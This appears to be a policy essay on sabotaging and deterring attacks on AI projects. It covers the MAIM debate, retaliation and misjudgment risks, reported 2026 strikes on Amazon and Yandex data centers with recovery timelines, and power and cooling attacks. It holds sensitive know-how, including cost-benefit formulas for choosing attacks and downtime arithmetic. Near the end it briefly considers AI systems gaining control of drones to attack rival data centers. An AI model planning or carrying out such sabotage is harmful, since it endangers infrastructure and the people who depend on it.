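With the same staff and a tenth of the compute, progress falls to about 35% of its former pace, and the 15-month wait becomes more than three and a half years. If AI systems do most of the research, losing chips also removes labor. Progress could then fall to a tenth of its former pace, and the wait would be about 13 years. New chips would arrive long before that in almost any scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. They show that an owner with hardly any compute and no way to get more can't rely on better algorithms to recover.

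The strike model links software progress to compute, but it also assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that efficiency gains more than offset the damage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes instead that software can't take off by itself. In its model, investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute slows software progress too. If this is right, long-lasting damage to the chip supply would hurt the victim more than the strike model suggests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successors as something that could come soon, "given enough compute," but not as inevitable.

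Some algorithms also give a smaller advantage when there is less compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with the older design it replaced, the transformer used compute about 6 times as efficiently in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as efficiently in runs of 10^17. That is a little more than a doubling for each tenfold increase in compute. If other advances behaved the same way, an owner who lost 90% of their compute would also lose about half of the efficiency gain, which would be roughly equivalent to losing 95% of the compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is probably only a small drag on an intelligence explosion, given how AI companies seem to measure their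 progress.

The evidence that algorithms are driving progress supports the case that attacks delay an AI system without defeating it, but less than it first appears to. It helps most if the owner keeps a moderate amount of compute and has already made the important discoveries, and least if an attacker strikes early and can cut off the supply of chips for years. Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

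### When a delay decides the race

A delay can still decide a race if it is longer than the leader's lead. Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at about six months in 2025. Suppose a leader is 12 months from superintelligence and a challenger is 18 months away. If the challenger's attack delays the leader by a year, the leader is then 24 months away, six months behind the challenger.

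| What happens | Leader finishes | Challenger finishes | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | Month 12 | Month 18 | Leader, by 6 months |
| The attack delays the leader by 12 months | Month 24 | Month 18 | Challenger, by 6 months |
| The leader pools its chips and loses only 3 months | Month 15 | Month 18 | Leader, by 3 months |
| The attack also costs the challenger 8 months, because both need the same chip factories | Month 24 | Month 26 | Leader, by 2 months |
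| The leader strikes back and delays the challenger by 12 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | Leader, by 6 months |

The order changes only if the attack delays the leader more than the challenger, by a margin larger than the lead. In the simplest case, where the challenger is not delayed, a one-year delay, the low end of the strike model's one-to-five-year range, would overturn a six-month lead even if the leader's weights were safe. But the challenger also has to avoid serious damage to its own program, and the last three rows show how its advantage could disappear.

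A delay of a few months might matter more than it used to. A commenter defending MAIM replied to Wildeford and Delaney that if AI starts to speed up its own development, a short delay can lead to a large gap in capability. That process may have begun. Cotra (2026) judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. At that speed, a company that makes no progress for six months misses what used to be a year of progress. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A delay of one to three years would then be very long compared with the time left in the race.

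This is a good reply to anyone who thinks backup copies make physical attacks pointless. It is weaker support for MAIM, which is supposed to stop states from racing at all. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If so, a state may as well race and hope the attack never comes. The problem is worse in the strike model, because a state that races and is hit still reaches superintelligence a few years later, while a state that gives up never does. For the threat to deter, the victim of an attack would have to lose more than the project, or a state that held back would have to get something in return, such as a promise of restraint it could verify.

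Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage doesn't have to stop a project to be useful. It would force a state determined to race to spend money on protection. Other states could also direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and so push the racing state toward safer ones. If that state refused to negotiate or allow inspections, it would confirm its rivals' suspicions and make stronger measures easier to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting all this would race regardless of the consequences.

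Much of this benefit comes from the threat of sabotage, and carrying out the threat could undo the benefit. The strike model's author thinks that time gained through missile strikes would be less valuable than time gained in other ways. The victim would probably disperse its best AI work to hardened sites, put it under military control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. If a state struck to give safety researchers two more years, its rival might use that time to build weapons.

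## The case that secure software still matters because open attack invites retaliation

An attacker who expects the victim to retaliate may decide not to attack. Missiles could destroy almost any power station or office block, yet outside wars hardly anyone fires them. Some people think the same restraint protects data centers, and that it comes from fear of retaliation, not physical defenses. Hackers can work cheaply, hide who they are and often cause damage that the victim can undo. A missile strike is visible, easier to trace and widely treated as an act of war. Unbreakable software would therefore deprive rivals of an option they use freely and leave only physical attacks, which they hesitate to make.

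### What an attack costs once retaliation is included

The burden of an attack includes whatever the attacker suffers in return. A rough formula is

burden = *w* + *a* × *r* × *H*

where *w* is the cost of the operation, *a* is the chance that the victim works out who did it, *r* is the chance that the victim then retaliates, and *H* is the extra harm that the retaliation does. The figures below are invented, and they assume that all three operations cost the same to carry out.

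| Attack | *w* | *a* | *r* | *H* | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hack | $50 million | 30% | 5% | $1 billion | $65 million |
| Sabotage by hired agents | $50 million | 40% | 25% | $10 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Missile strike | $50 million | 100% | 50% | $100 billion | $50.05 billion |

The missile strike costs the attacker 770 times as much as the hack, even though the weapons are no more expensive. If stopping a rival's project is worth $1 billion to the attacker, a hack is worth trying with a 7% chance of success, while a missile strike isn't worth it even if it is certain to work.

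Governments sometimes seem to reason this way. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2022) discusses the argument that leaders who hack can deny responsibility, which makes retaliation less likely. Its main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The US and Israel allegedly built it and used it as a substitute for Israeli air strikes. Hacks can also be easy to recover from. When hackers disrupted Ukraine's largest commercial bank in February 2022, it restored its services within hours.

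### Punishment and denial

A state can deter an attacker by denial, which means convincing them that the attack would probably fail, or by punishment, which means convincing them that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded. Karl Mueller of RAND, a US policy research organization, applies both ideas to AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Denial includes intercepting weapons, hiding or hardening sites, and keeping spare capacity. The owner pays for most of this in advance, and a rival can still attack whatever is left unprotected. Punishment can be cheaper because the US and China already maintain large armed forces, but the rival has to believe the threat.

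Mueller adds that denial is a poor deterrent to hacking, because hackers have little to lose and may as well try even when the odds are tiny. Perfect software would reduce those odds to zero and push attackers toward missiles. The threat of punishment works better against missiles because, Mueller thinks, no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Secure software and the threat of retaliation therefore reinforce each other.

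Threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter an attack, though. A state that was losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own data centers to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the rival might doubt that it would follow through. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a threat also has to contain some reassurance, because a rival that expects to suffer anyway has no reason to hold back. A country on the verge of dominating all others would find it hard to offer that reassurance.

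Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM is that its strikes could themselves be deterred. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said the US might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would probably be even more dangerous for the attacker. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the US commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and conceals their progress. They admit this would be risky.

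The 2018 policy also means that hacking isn't always safe. Retaliation may depend more on the amount of damage than on the kind of weapon. Mueller is certain that limited or ambiguous attacks could stay below the threshold for a nuclear response, but nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold is. Announcing it would make the threat more credible, but would also tell rivals how much they could get away with. Hendrycks and Khoja think vagueness is useful here. US generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

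### Misjudging a rival's progress

In 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized MAIM as hard to believe and dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their main points. Neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. (The strike model's conservative count was several dozen targets, so this objection depends on how much an attacker needs to destroy.) Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

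*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes how American sabotage could start a needless conflict. Suppose the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The US could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new algorithm that puts China far ahead, since an algorithm doesn't show up in satellite images.

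Secure software would make both mistakes more likely by stopping rivals from spying through computer networks. This weakens the case that it would keep the peace. A government that can't see into a rival's project has less evidence to justify a war but more to fear. Arnold describes how this fear could grow, with each side expecting the other to attack at the first sign of a breakthrough and so considering an attack of its own. Inspections could replace some of the lost information. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on them, and argue that the race to superintelligence creates the risk of misjudgment whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

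Mazarr would rather have both powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects resilient enough that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war between the two sides because each had a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Unbreakable software fits this plan because it protects a project without threatening anyone.

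### Do states turn to force when they cannot hack?

The position depends on what would-be hackers do once hacking stops working. If states hack as a substitute for force, some of them will turn to force. If they hack to support their armed forces, secure software could weaken their military attacks too. If hacking and force are mostly unrelated, secure software stops the hacks without changing the number of strikes.

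Older data support the last possibility. Kostyuk and Gartzke compared cyber and conventional campaigns between rival states from 2000 to 2010 and found that states mostly used them independently. Breaking into a network takes a long time, so it is hard to coordinate with troop movements. Cyber and conventional campaigns also serve different goals. Hacking is best for getting or shaping information, but taking a neighbor's land still requires crossing the border. In *Fighting in Cyberspace*, Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024) found an indirect link between the two. As internet access grows, countries become more aggressive in cyberspace, while the accompanying economic changes make conquest less useful.

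*Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) examined individual events in Ukraine and Syria, including 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria between 2011 and 2016. It found no clear sign that hackers and fighters were responding to each other. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen) examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and found few that aimed for a decisive effect.

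In more recent wars, hacking has accompanied force, but the timing has varied. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't*, Russia launched one wave of cyberattacks a month before invading Ukraine and another in the final 24 hours. Hamas began its cyberattacks twelve minutes after its assault on Israel in October 2023, and Israel appears to have waited almost a week after bombing Iran in June 2025. MP-IDSA's *Cyber Operations in the Israel–US Conflict with Iran* reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the top US general called the military's cyber and space commands the "first movers." RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* describes hacking in Venezuela and Ukraine as mattering most at the start of a campaign. If hackers now help bombers get through, secure software could make air strikes harder, but only if it protected air defenses and military communications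 as well as the AI system.

Most of this research is about wars over land or governments. Slowing a rival's technology is more like Stuxnet, where hacking replaced force for a while, but Israel still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observes that in Ukraine, Russia later tried to achieve by force what it had failed to achieve by subversion. These cases suggest that a determined government won't necessarily give up when hacking fails. They don't prove that failed hacking causes wars, and neither Iran nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons.

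### Crises with fewer warnings

Without the milder measures on MAIM's ladder, a crisis might escalate directly to violence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney therefore suggests that people who favor MAIM not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival who can still hack is less likely to resort to force.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) complicates this objection. In calm periods, hacking can release pressure that might otherwise lead to fighting. But it tempts states to act early when war seems likely, because cyber weapons seem to work best by surprise. Unhackable software would remove both effects, so it might make a sudden crisis safer but a long dispute more dangerous.

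Suppose rivals would have hacked each other's AI projects 40 times, and in one in ten of those cases the attacker launches a missile strike instead when hacking becomes impossible. Secure software then replaces 40 hacks with 4 missile strikes. An owner who worries only about the number of attacks is much better off. But the world as a whole is worse off if a strike is more than ten times as bad as a hack, and a strike between nuclear powers could be far worse than that.

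Another objection is what the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls the capability/vulnerability paradox. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) argues that digital technology makes armed forces stronger but also gives enemies something valuable to attack. The weaker side has a reason to strike first because it can't win unless it cripples the stronger side's networks. The stronger side knows this and may strike first to protect them. Schneider sees a precedent in Japan's dependence on imported oil. The threat that an American embargo would immobilize the Japanese navy weighed heavily in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

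The paradox depends partly on hackers having an advantage over defenders, so unbreakable software would weaken it. However, Schneider also includes physical attacks on digital systems. A 2019 paper by Schneider identifies centralization and dependence on data as sources of instability, and large AI data centers involve a lot of both. Secure software might even increase the danger, because generals who trusted it would let more of their operations depend on AI.

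Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in March 2026 show how military use of a data center can make it a target. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military ran some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that used Claude. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. Outsiders do not seem to know whether the strikes disrupted any of that work.

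### Strikes that retaliation did not prevent

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers in 2026, although each faced an enemy that could hit back. This is the most direct evidence against relying on the threat of retaliation to deter attacks. Ukraine struck Yandex's data centers inside Russia even though Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and Ukraine has none.

All three countries were already at war. *H* in the formula counts only extra harm, so a country already under bombardment has less to lose by hitting one more target. The strikes show that a nuclear arsenal doesn't stop limited attacks on data centers once a war is under way, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a country at peace would start a war by attacking one.

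Even so, an owner can't count on peace. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the US or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken that country's military or economy, even if the war didn't start over AI. The threat of retaliation could therefore be a much weaker deterrent when armies depend on AI the most.

### Physical attacks that the attacker can deny

A state could also hire criminals or other proxies to sabotage a site and then deny any involvement. If it has this option, secure software in the invented figures above raises the attacker's lowest burden from $65 million to $1.05 billion, making it only 16 times as high, rather than 770 times. Mueller warns that threats may do very little to deter a state that expects to stay hidden. When undersea cables have been damaged, governments have struggled even to establish whether anyone attacked them.

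AI could make this worse. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a victim would punish for an attack by an autonomous swarm with no clear operator. A victim has to identify the saboteur in order to retaliate, even though MAIM itself doesn't require anyone to do so.

But attacks small enough to deny usually achieve less, as Mueller points out, and stopping a large project might take many of them. If each attack independently has a 40% chance of exposing the attacker, five attacks have a 92% chance of doing so. Proxies therefore seem better suited to harassing an AI project than to stopping it, unless one act of sabotage could cause a very long delay. Better ways to identify attackers would help, and Mueller considers them clearly worth having because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone.

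### Whether restraint holds between nuclear powers

The disagreement comes down to whether governments hold back when each can destroy the other. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war. They have fought smaller ones. In May 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. A limited strike on a data center would fall somewhere between those smaller clashes and a major war.

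Superintelligence might also change what the two sides have to lose. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other even with advanced AI. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. A government that believed that might see little difference between being destroyed in a war now and being at a rival's mercy later, and the threat of retaliation would lose much of its power. Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

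Delaney estimates that if China expected near-total disempowerment, there is about a 60% chance it would delay American AI by at least six months through some form of attack. That estimate includes hacking, so the chance would presumably be lower if force were the only option, but nobody seems to have estimated how much lower.

We may not soon learn from history whether the threat of retaliation deters physical attacks. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, observe that successful deterrence leaves no evidence, which is why researchers turn to wargames. The most informative real case would be a nuclear power that held back from attacking even though it believed a rival was about to pull far ahead in AI, could not hack the project, and had missiles that could reach it.

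## How lasting the damage is: the data center strikes of 2026

By 2026, the threat of retaliation had already failed to protect data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. The aftermath is the best evidence so far on whether a strike causes a brief outage or a lasting loss. An attacker doesn't gain much from cheap drones if owners can recover within weeks, but could overturn a lead in a race if owners lose most of their capacity for a year.

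| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | Iran | Two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and, through a near miss, one in Bahrain |
| April | Iran | Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again |
| By late September | Russia | Data centers in Ukraine |
| October 8, 9 and 11 | Ukraine | Three of Yandex's six data centers in Russia |
| October 14 | Ukraine | A data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank |
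| October 18 | Ukraine | A data center serving VKontakte, a Russian social network |

The October dates come from *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The victims lost service, stored data and computing capacity, which came back at very different speeds.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into 39 regions around the world. Each region has at least three "availability zones," each made up of one or more data centers. The zones are spaced apart so that a fire or power failure stops only one of them. When one building in a zone fails, the others normally take over its work. Soon after the strikes, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026) warned that this stops working when several buildings in a zone fail, because the rest may not have the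 capacity for all the work.

The March strikes did more damage than this design allows for. Drones "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). An AWS notice, reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*, said two of the UAE's three zones had serious problems. The third was working normally, except for some services that relied on the other two. Many customers had prepared to lose one zone. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard recovery arrangements failed because the attack damaged several sites at once.

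The outage spread in April, when a second zone in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline. An internal Amazon memo reported by Tom's Hardware gave no timeline for restoring either region. By September, AWS was also listing the UAE's third zone as affected. Later strikes or the zone's dependence on its neighbors may explain this.

Customers who hadn't copied their data before the strikes had few options afterwards. MongoDB, which runs databases for other businesses on AWS, warned in May that its customers' systems in Bahrain were down and that nobody could move, back up or restore them. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) adds that customers had no way at that point to recover data held only in that region.

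On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS acknowledged that some of the data was gone for good:

- In the UAE, it could not restore resources and data "hosted exclusively" in one of the three zones. It was still working on the other two.
- In Bahrain, it could not restore anything hosted exclusively in the region.

News accounts describe this loss differently. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Associated Press both refer to data at two facilities. Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, lists one zone in the UAE and all three in Bahrain. Slashdot's version is closer to Amazon's wording in the two notices, which Markovic (2026) quotes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. But AWS said only that the damage in Bahrain affected "multiple" zones,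 so drones may not have damaged all three. The word "exclusively" also limits the loss, because a customer who kept data in Bahrain and a copy in Europe could still use the copy.

Bahrain lost more than the UAE, although the March drones directly hit two sites in the UAE and only came near one in Bahrain. The number of zones that fail seems to matter more than the number of direct hits.

AWS said in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon had said earlier that many customers affected in Bahrain were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Customers who restored backups may not have recovered everything, since an overnight backup doesn't include the next day's work.

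Capacity in the Gulf has been much slower to return. In May, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. In September, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and gave no date for restoring service. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, when the region may have been offline for nine months.

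Some of this delay was probably a choice. The war made it risky to install new equipment, and AWS could serve its customers from elsewhere. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter. Amazon reportedly gave customers $150 million in credits after the first strikes, which is less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue. A company that depended on its Gulf sites might have rebuilt them sooner.

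### The effect on future construction

Iran's Revolutionary Guard also claimed to have struck Oracle, another American cloud company, reportedly at a site in Dubai. Tech and Business' *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon AWS Availability Zones 'Hard Down'* treats this as a claim, whereas Amazon's own status reports show the damage there. An attacker's claim of a hit is weak evidence that damage occurred and doesn't show how long recovery would take.

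The strikes on Amazon may have affected an AI site that no drone had hit. In September, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that UAE officials were revising their plans for AI data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the huge Stargate campus is reportedly under review, though it may still go ahead in another form. The UAE is also considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

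The strike model's estimate of a one-to-five-year delay assumed that a country would keep building on schedule after an attack. What happened in the Gulf is some evidence against that assumption, since even strikes on fairly ordinary cloud sites unsettled plans for a major AI campus. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, and the cost of insuring such assets in the region has risen.

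Amazon kept building elsewhere, though. A few weeks before its September announcement, it unveiled a $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana. The threat of attack can apparently discourage investment in one region without much reducing a global company's total investment. A government that wanted its AI industry on its own soil would have a harder time if an enemy could reach all of its territory.

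### Ukraine's data abroad and Russia's data at home

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers shortly before Ukraine struck Russian ones. The Associated Press reports that the Russian attacks disrupted internet service and television broadcasts in Ukraine. The damage was limited because Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries. These copies protected records the government needed, but they couldn't replace equipment inside the country, so Ukrainians could still lose their internet connection.

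Russia does the opposite and requires companies to store data at home. The policy is meant to keep the data under Russian control, but it also keeps all of it within range of Ukrainian drones. Nick Reiners of the consulting firm Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that this makes Russia's data easier to take down, and that Russia doesn't have enough air defense to cover such a large country.

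The rule still lets a company make several copies and spread them across Russia. Its main drawback in October may have been that it limited where Yandex's customers could go when space in Russia ran short. Ukraine, by contrast, could rely on countries that Russia was unwilling to bomb.

### Yandex's drill for losing one site

Yandex had prepared for a smaller disaster than the one it faced. It regularly shut down one of its six data centers and shifted the load to the others, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If the six sites were equal in size, Yandex could use at most five-sixths (83%) of its total capacity and still handle the loss of one. To handle the loss of three, it could use at most 50%.

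That would have left half of its equipment idle in normal times, a very expensive precaution for a company that, as Meduza points out, hadn't designed its data centers with drone attacks in mind. On October 11, Yandex changed its user agreement to treat drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control and to disclaim liability for the consequences.

Ukrainian drones hit three sites in four days. Meduza (2026) reported that two shut down completely and the third lost several modules. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud, which rents computing and storage to other companies, went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that it had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised its customers to rent backup space from three competitors. One of them, VK Cloud, belongs to the same group as VKontakte, whose data center Ukraine struck about a week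 later.

Russians couldn't order taxis or food, make payments, check their email or use Yandex's voice assistant. Some people with money in Yandex's payment service said they couldn't buy food, although the company said their funds were safe. Banks, retailers and news sites that depended on Yandex also had outages, as did services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Courts reportedly postponed hearings. People in Kazakhstan, Armenia, Serbia and several other countries also had trouble with Yandex's apps.

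The Gulf strikes disrupted two of AWS's 39 regions, so customers could move to other AWS data centers. Yandex, however, lost half its data centers, wholly or partly, within days and had to send customers to its rivals.

### What Yandex recovered, and when

Yandex Disk, a service that stores people's documents and photos, recovered almost completely:

- On October 28, 20 days after the first strike, CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026) reported that users could reach 96% of the stored data.
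- On November 19, the figure was 99.55% and the main functions were working again, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026).
- On December 2, eight weeks after the first strike, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files.

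Yandex Cloud did worse. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that engineers had restored 97.16% of customer data by November 10 but had given up on the other 2.84%. The company attributed the loss to severe equipment damage and its platform's lack of backups. The lost data could come to about 100,000 terabytes and could include everything that some customers had.

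Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, even though the data had to stay in Russia. A Russian industry lobbyist interviewed in Vesti's *Эксперт рассказал, благодаря чему "Яндекс" смог оперативно восстановить данные* credits the recovery to companies keeping synchronized copies in several places. The lobbyist had a reason to praise the companies, and Vesti is a state outlet, but Yandex Cloud's figures support the explanation. Yandex has since turned backups on by default, and ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that the company is spreading the platform's computing over new independent sites in Russia's regions.

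An AI system's weights are small enough to back up easily, but training data and records of experiments can be much larger. A developer that backed up only the weights could lose the data and records permanently and have to repeat some of the work.

All the percentages come from Yandex and measure access to data, not computing capacity. Experts told Kommersant in October that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, or until around April 2027. Most of the experts in the Associated Press story expected repairs to take months, if not years. Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, so it presumably expected more than minor disruption. Amazon, which has far better access to equipment, still hadn't restored its Gulf sites after six months.

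Much less is publicly known about the other two Russian companies, which, like Yandex, have said little about the damage. The Associated Press calls the Sberbank site a data center and AI hub, while the Council on Foreign Relations says it was still under construction. If it was, the bank mostly lost capacity it had planned to use later, so outages would be a poor measure of the damage.

### The effect on Russian AI

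The Yandex sites that were hit housed three supercomputers that the company uses to train AI models, two of them at the first site. In the days after the strikes, Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that Russia was now far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected a setback, because Russia would struggle to replace the machines' Nvidia chips.

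On October 26, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations. They were not yet back online, but Yandex planned to use them again to train language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). In November, *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the supercomputers as damaged. Yandex knows more about its machines than outsiders do, but it has reasons to play down any damage, to reassure customers and to deny Ukraine a success.

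If Yandex is right, the attack interrupted AI training at the first site for at least 18 days without destroying the hardware, which shows that an owner can sometimes rescue the chips from an unusable building. If the chips were destroyed, the loss could last for years. The strikes also disrupted Yandex's voice assistant and AI chatbots, so users lost access to existing AI systems whatever happened to the training machines.

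Neither version would change the global AI race much. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a Kremlin-aligned university has estimated that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the US and China. Yandex's machines are also tiny by the standards of leading AI companies. A 20-petaflop supercomputer does 2 × 10^16 operations per second on the usual test, and perhaps ten times as many in the less precise arithmetic used for AI training. At the faster speed, it would need about 16 years to do 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Kaplan.

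### Applying these cases to a large AI developer

Yandex's supercomputers were easier to rescue because they were small. An ordinary data center may have enough room and power for a few thousand chips. The owner of a one-gigawatt campus with several hundred thousand chips would have to find another gigawatt of power and the cooling to match. Even if every chip survived, most might sit in storage until the owner repaired the old site or finished a new one.

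A reasonable first guess is that such an owner would be without the capacity for six months, given what experts said about Yandex and how long Amazon has taken. If an attack puts half of a developer's chips out of action for that long, the developer loses three months' worth of computing, provided it can do its research equally well on the other half. But if its most important training run needs all the chips at once, that run stops for the full six months.

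If the leader is six months ahead of a challenger whose program is intact, a three-month delay would still leave it ahead, but a six-month delay would erase its lead. The same strike could therefore erase one developer's lead but not another's, depending on how well each can divide up its work.

The six-month figure could easily be too long or too short. Yandex has trouble buying chips, and Amazon had little need to hurry, so a rich developer in a desperate race might recover faster than either. But it would need far more equipment than they did, possibly at a time when every other AI company was trying to buy the same chips. An enemy that cared about the race would also have a strong reason to strike again during repairs, as Iran did in Bahrain.

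Other features of these cases make them an imperfect guide to conflict between AI systems. The attackers were states that already had drones, intelligence services and a war under way. An AI system would need a government's help or control over similar forces to do the same. The targets were mostly ordinary cloud sites, where thousands of customers could each arrange their own move, and both Amazon and Yandex still had working data centers elsewhere. A frontier training run has one owner and may have only one site large enough for it, and nobody has yet attacked a site like that.

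## Whether cutting power, cooling or cables is enough

An attacker could also leave the computers alone and go after the things that keep them running. This would suit someone who can't get a drone through to the building, or who hopes that a blackout will bring a milder response than an explosion. How well it works depends mainly on two lengths of time. If repairs take *R* days and the owner's backup lasts *B* days, the AI system is down for

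max(0, *R* − *B*)

days. An attack that takes two weeks to repair, against a backup that lasts two days, stops the system for 12 days. An attacker who can repeat this every 30 days keeps it down 40% of the time. If the backup outlasts the repair, the attack achieves nothing.

### Running without the grid

Most data centers take their electricity from the public grid. According to the Modern War Institute article, they usually protect against blackouts with uninterruptible power supplies and industrial-scale generators. An uninterruptible supply is typically a bank of batteries that takes over instantly. It often lasts only minutes, but that is long enough for the generators to start. The generators can then run until their fuel is gone, often for a day or two on what the site stores and for longer if trucks can deliver more.

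Backup diesel generators work much better for an ordinary data center than for a big AI campus. A generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per liter of diesel, so a 20-megawatt data center needs about 120,000 liters a day, or four large tanker trucks. A one-gigawatt campus would need 200 trucks a day. Its owner might buy enough generators to save the work in progress and keep the most important machines running, but probably couldn't run everything on diesel for weeks.

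Fuel can also run short in a war. *Energy System Resilience*, the International Energy Agency's 2026 study of Ukraine, says that shortages right after Russia's 2022 invasion threatened the supply for generators at hospitals, water utilities and telecommunications networks. But Ukraine has mostly had enough diesel since Russia began its sustained attacks on the grid.

Large batteries could cover a somewhat longer outage. In 2025, the Ukrainian energy company DTEK and its partner Fluence built a 200-megawatt battery system, spread over six sites, that can run at full power for two hours. It cost €125 million and took six months to build, after years of planning. Five such systems, costing €625 million, could power a one-gigawatt campus for two hours. That would be enough for a brief fault, but a badly damaged grid takes much longer to repair.

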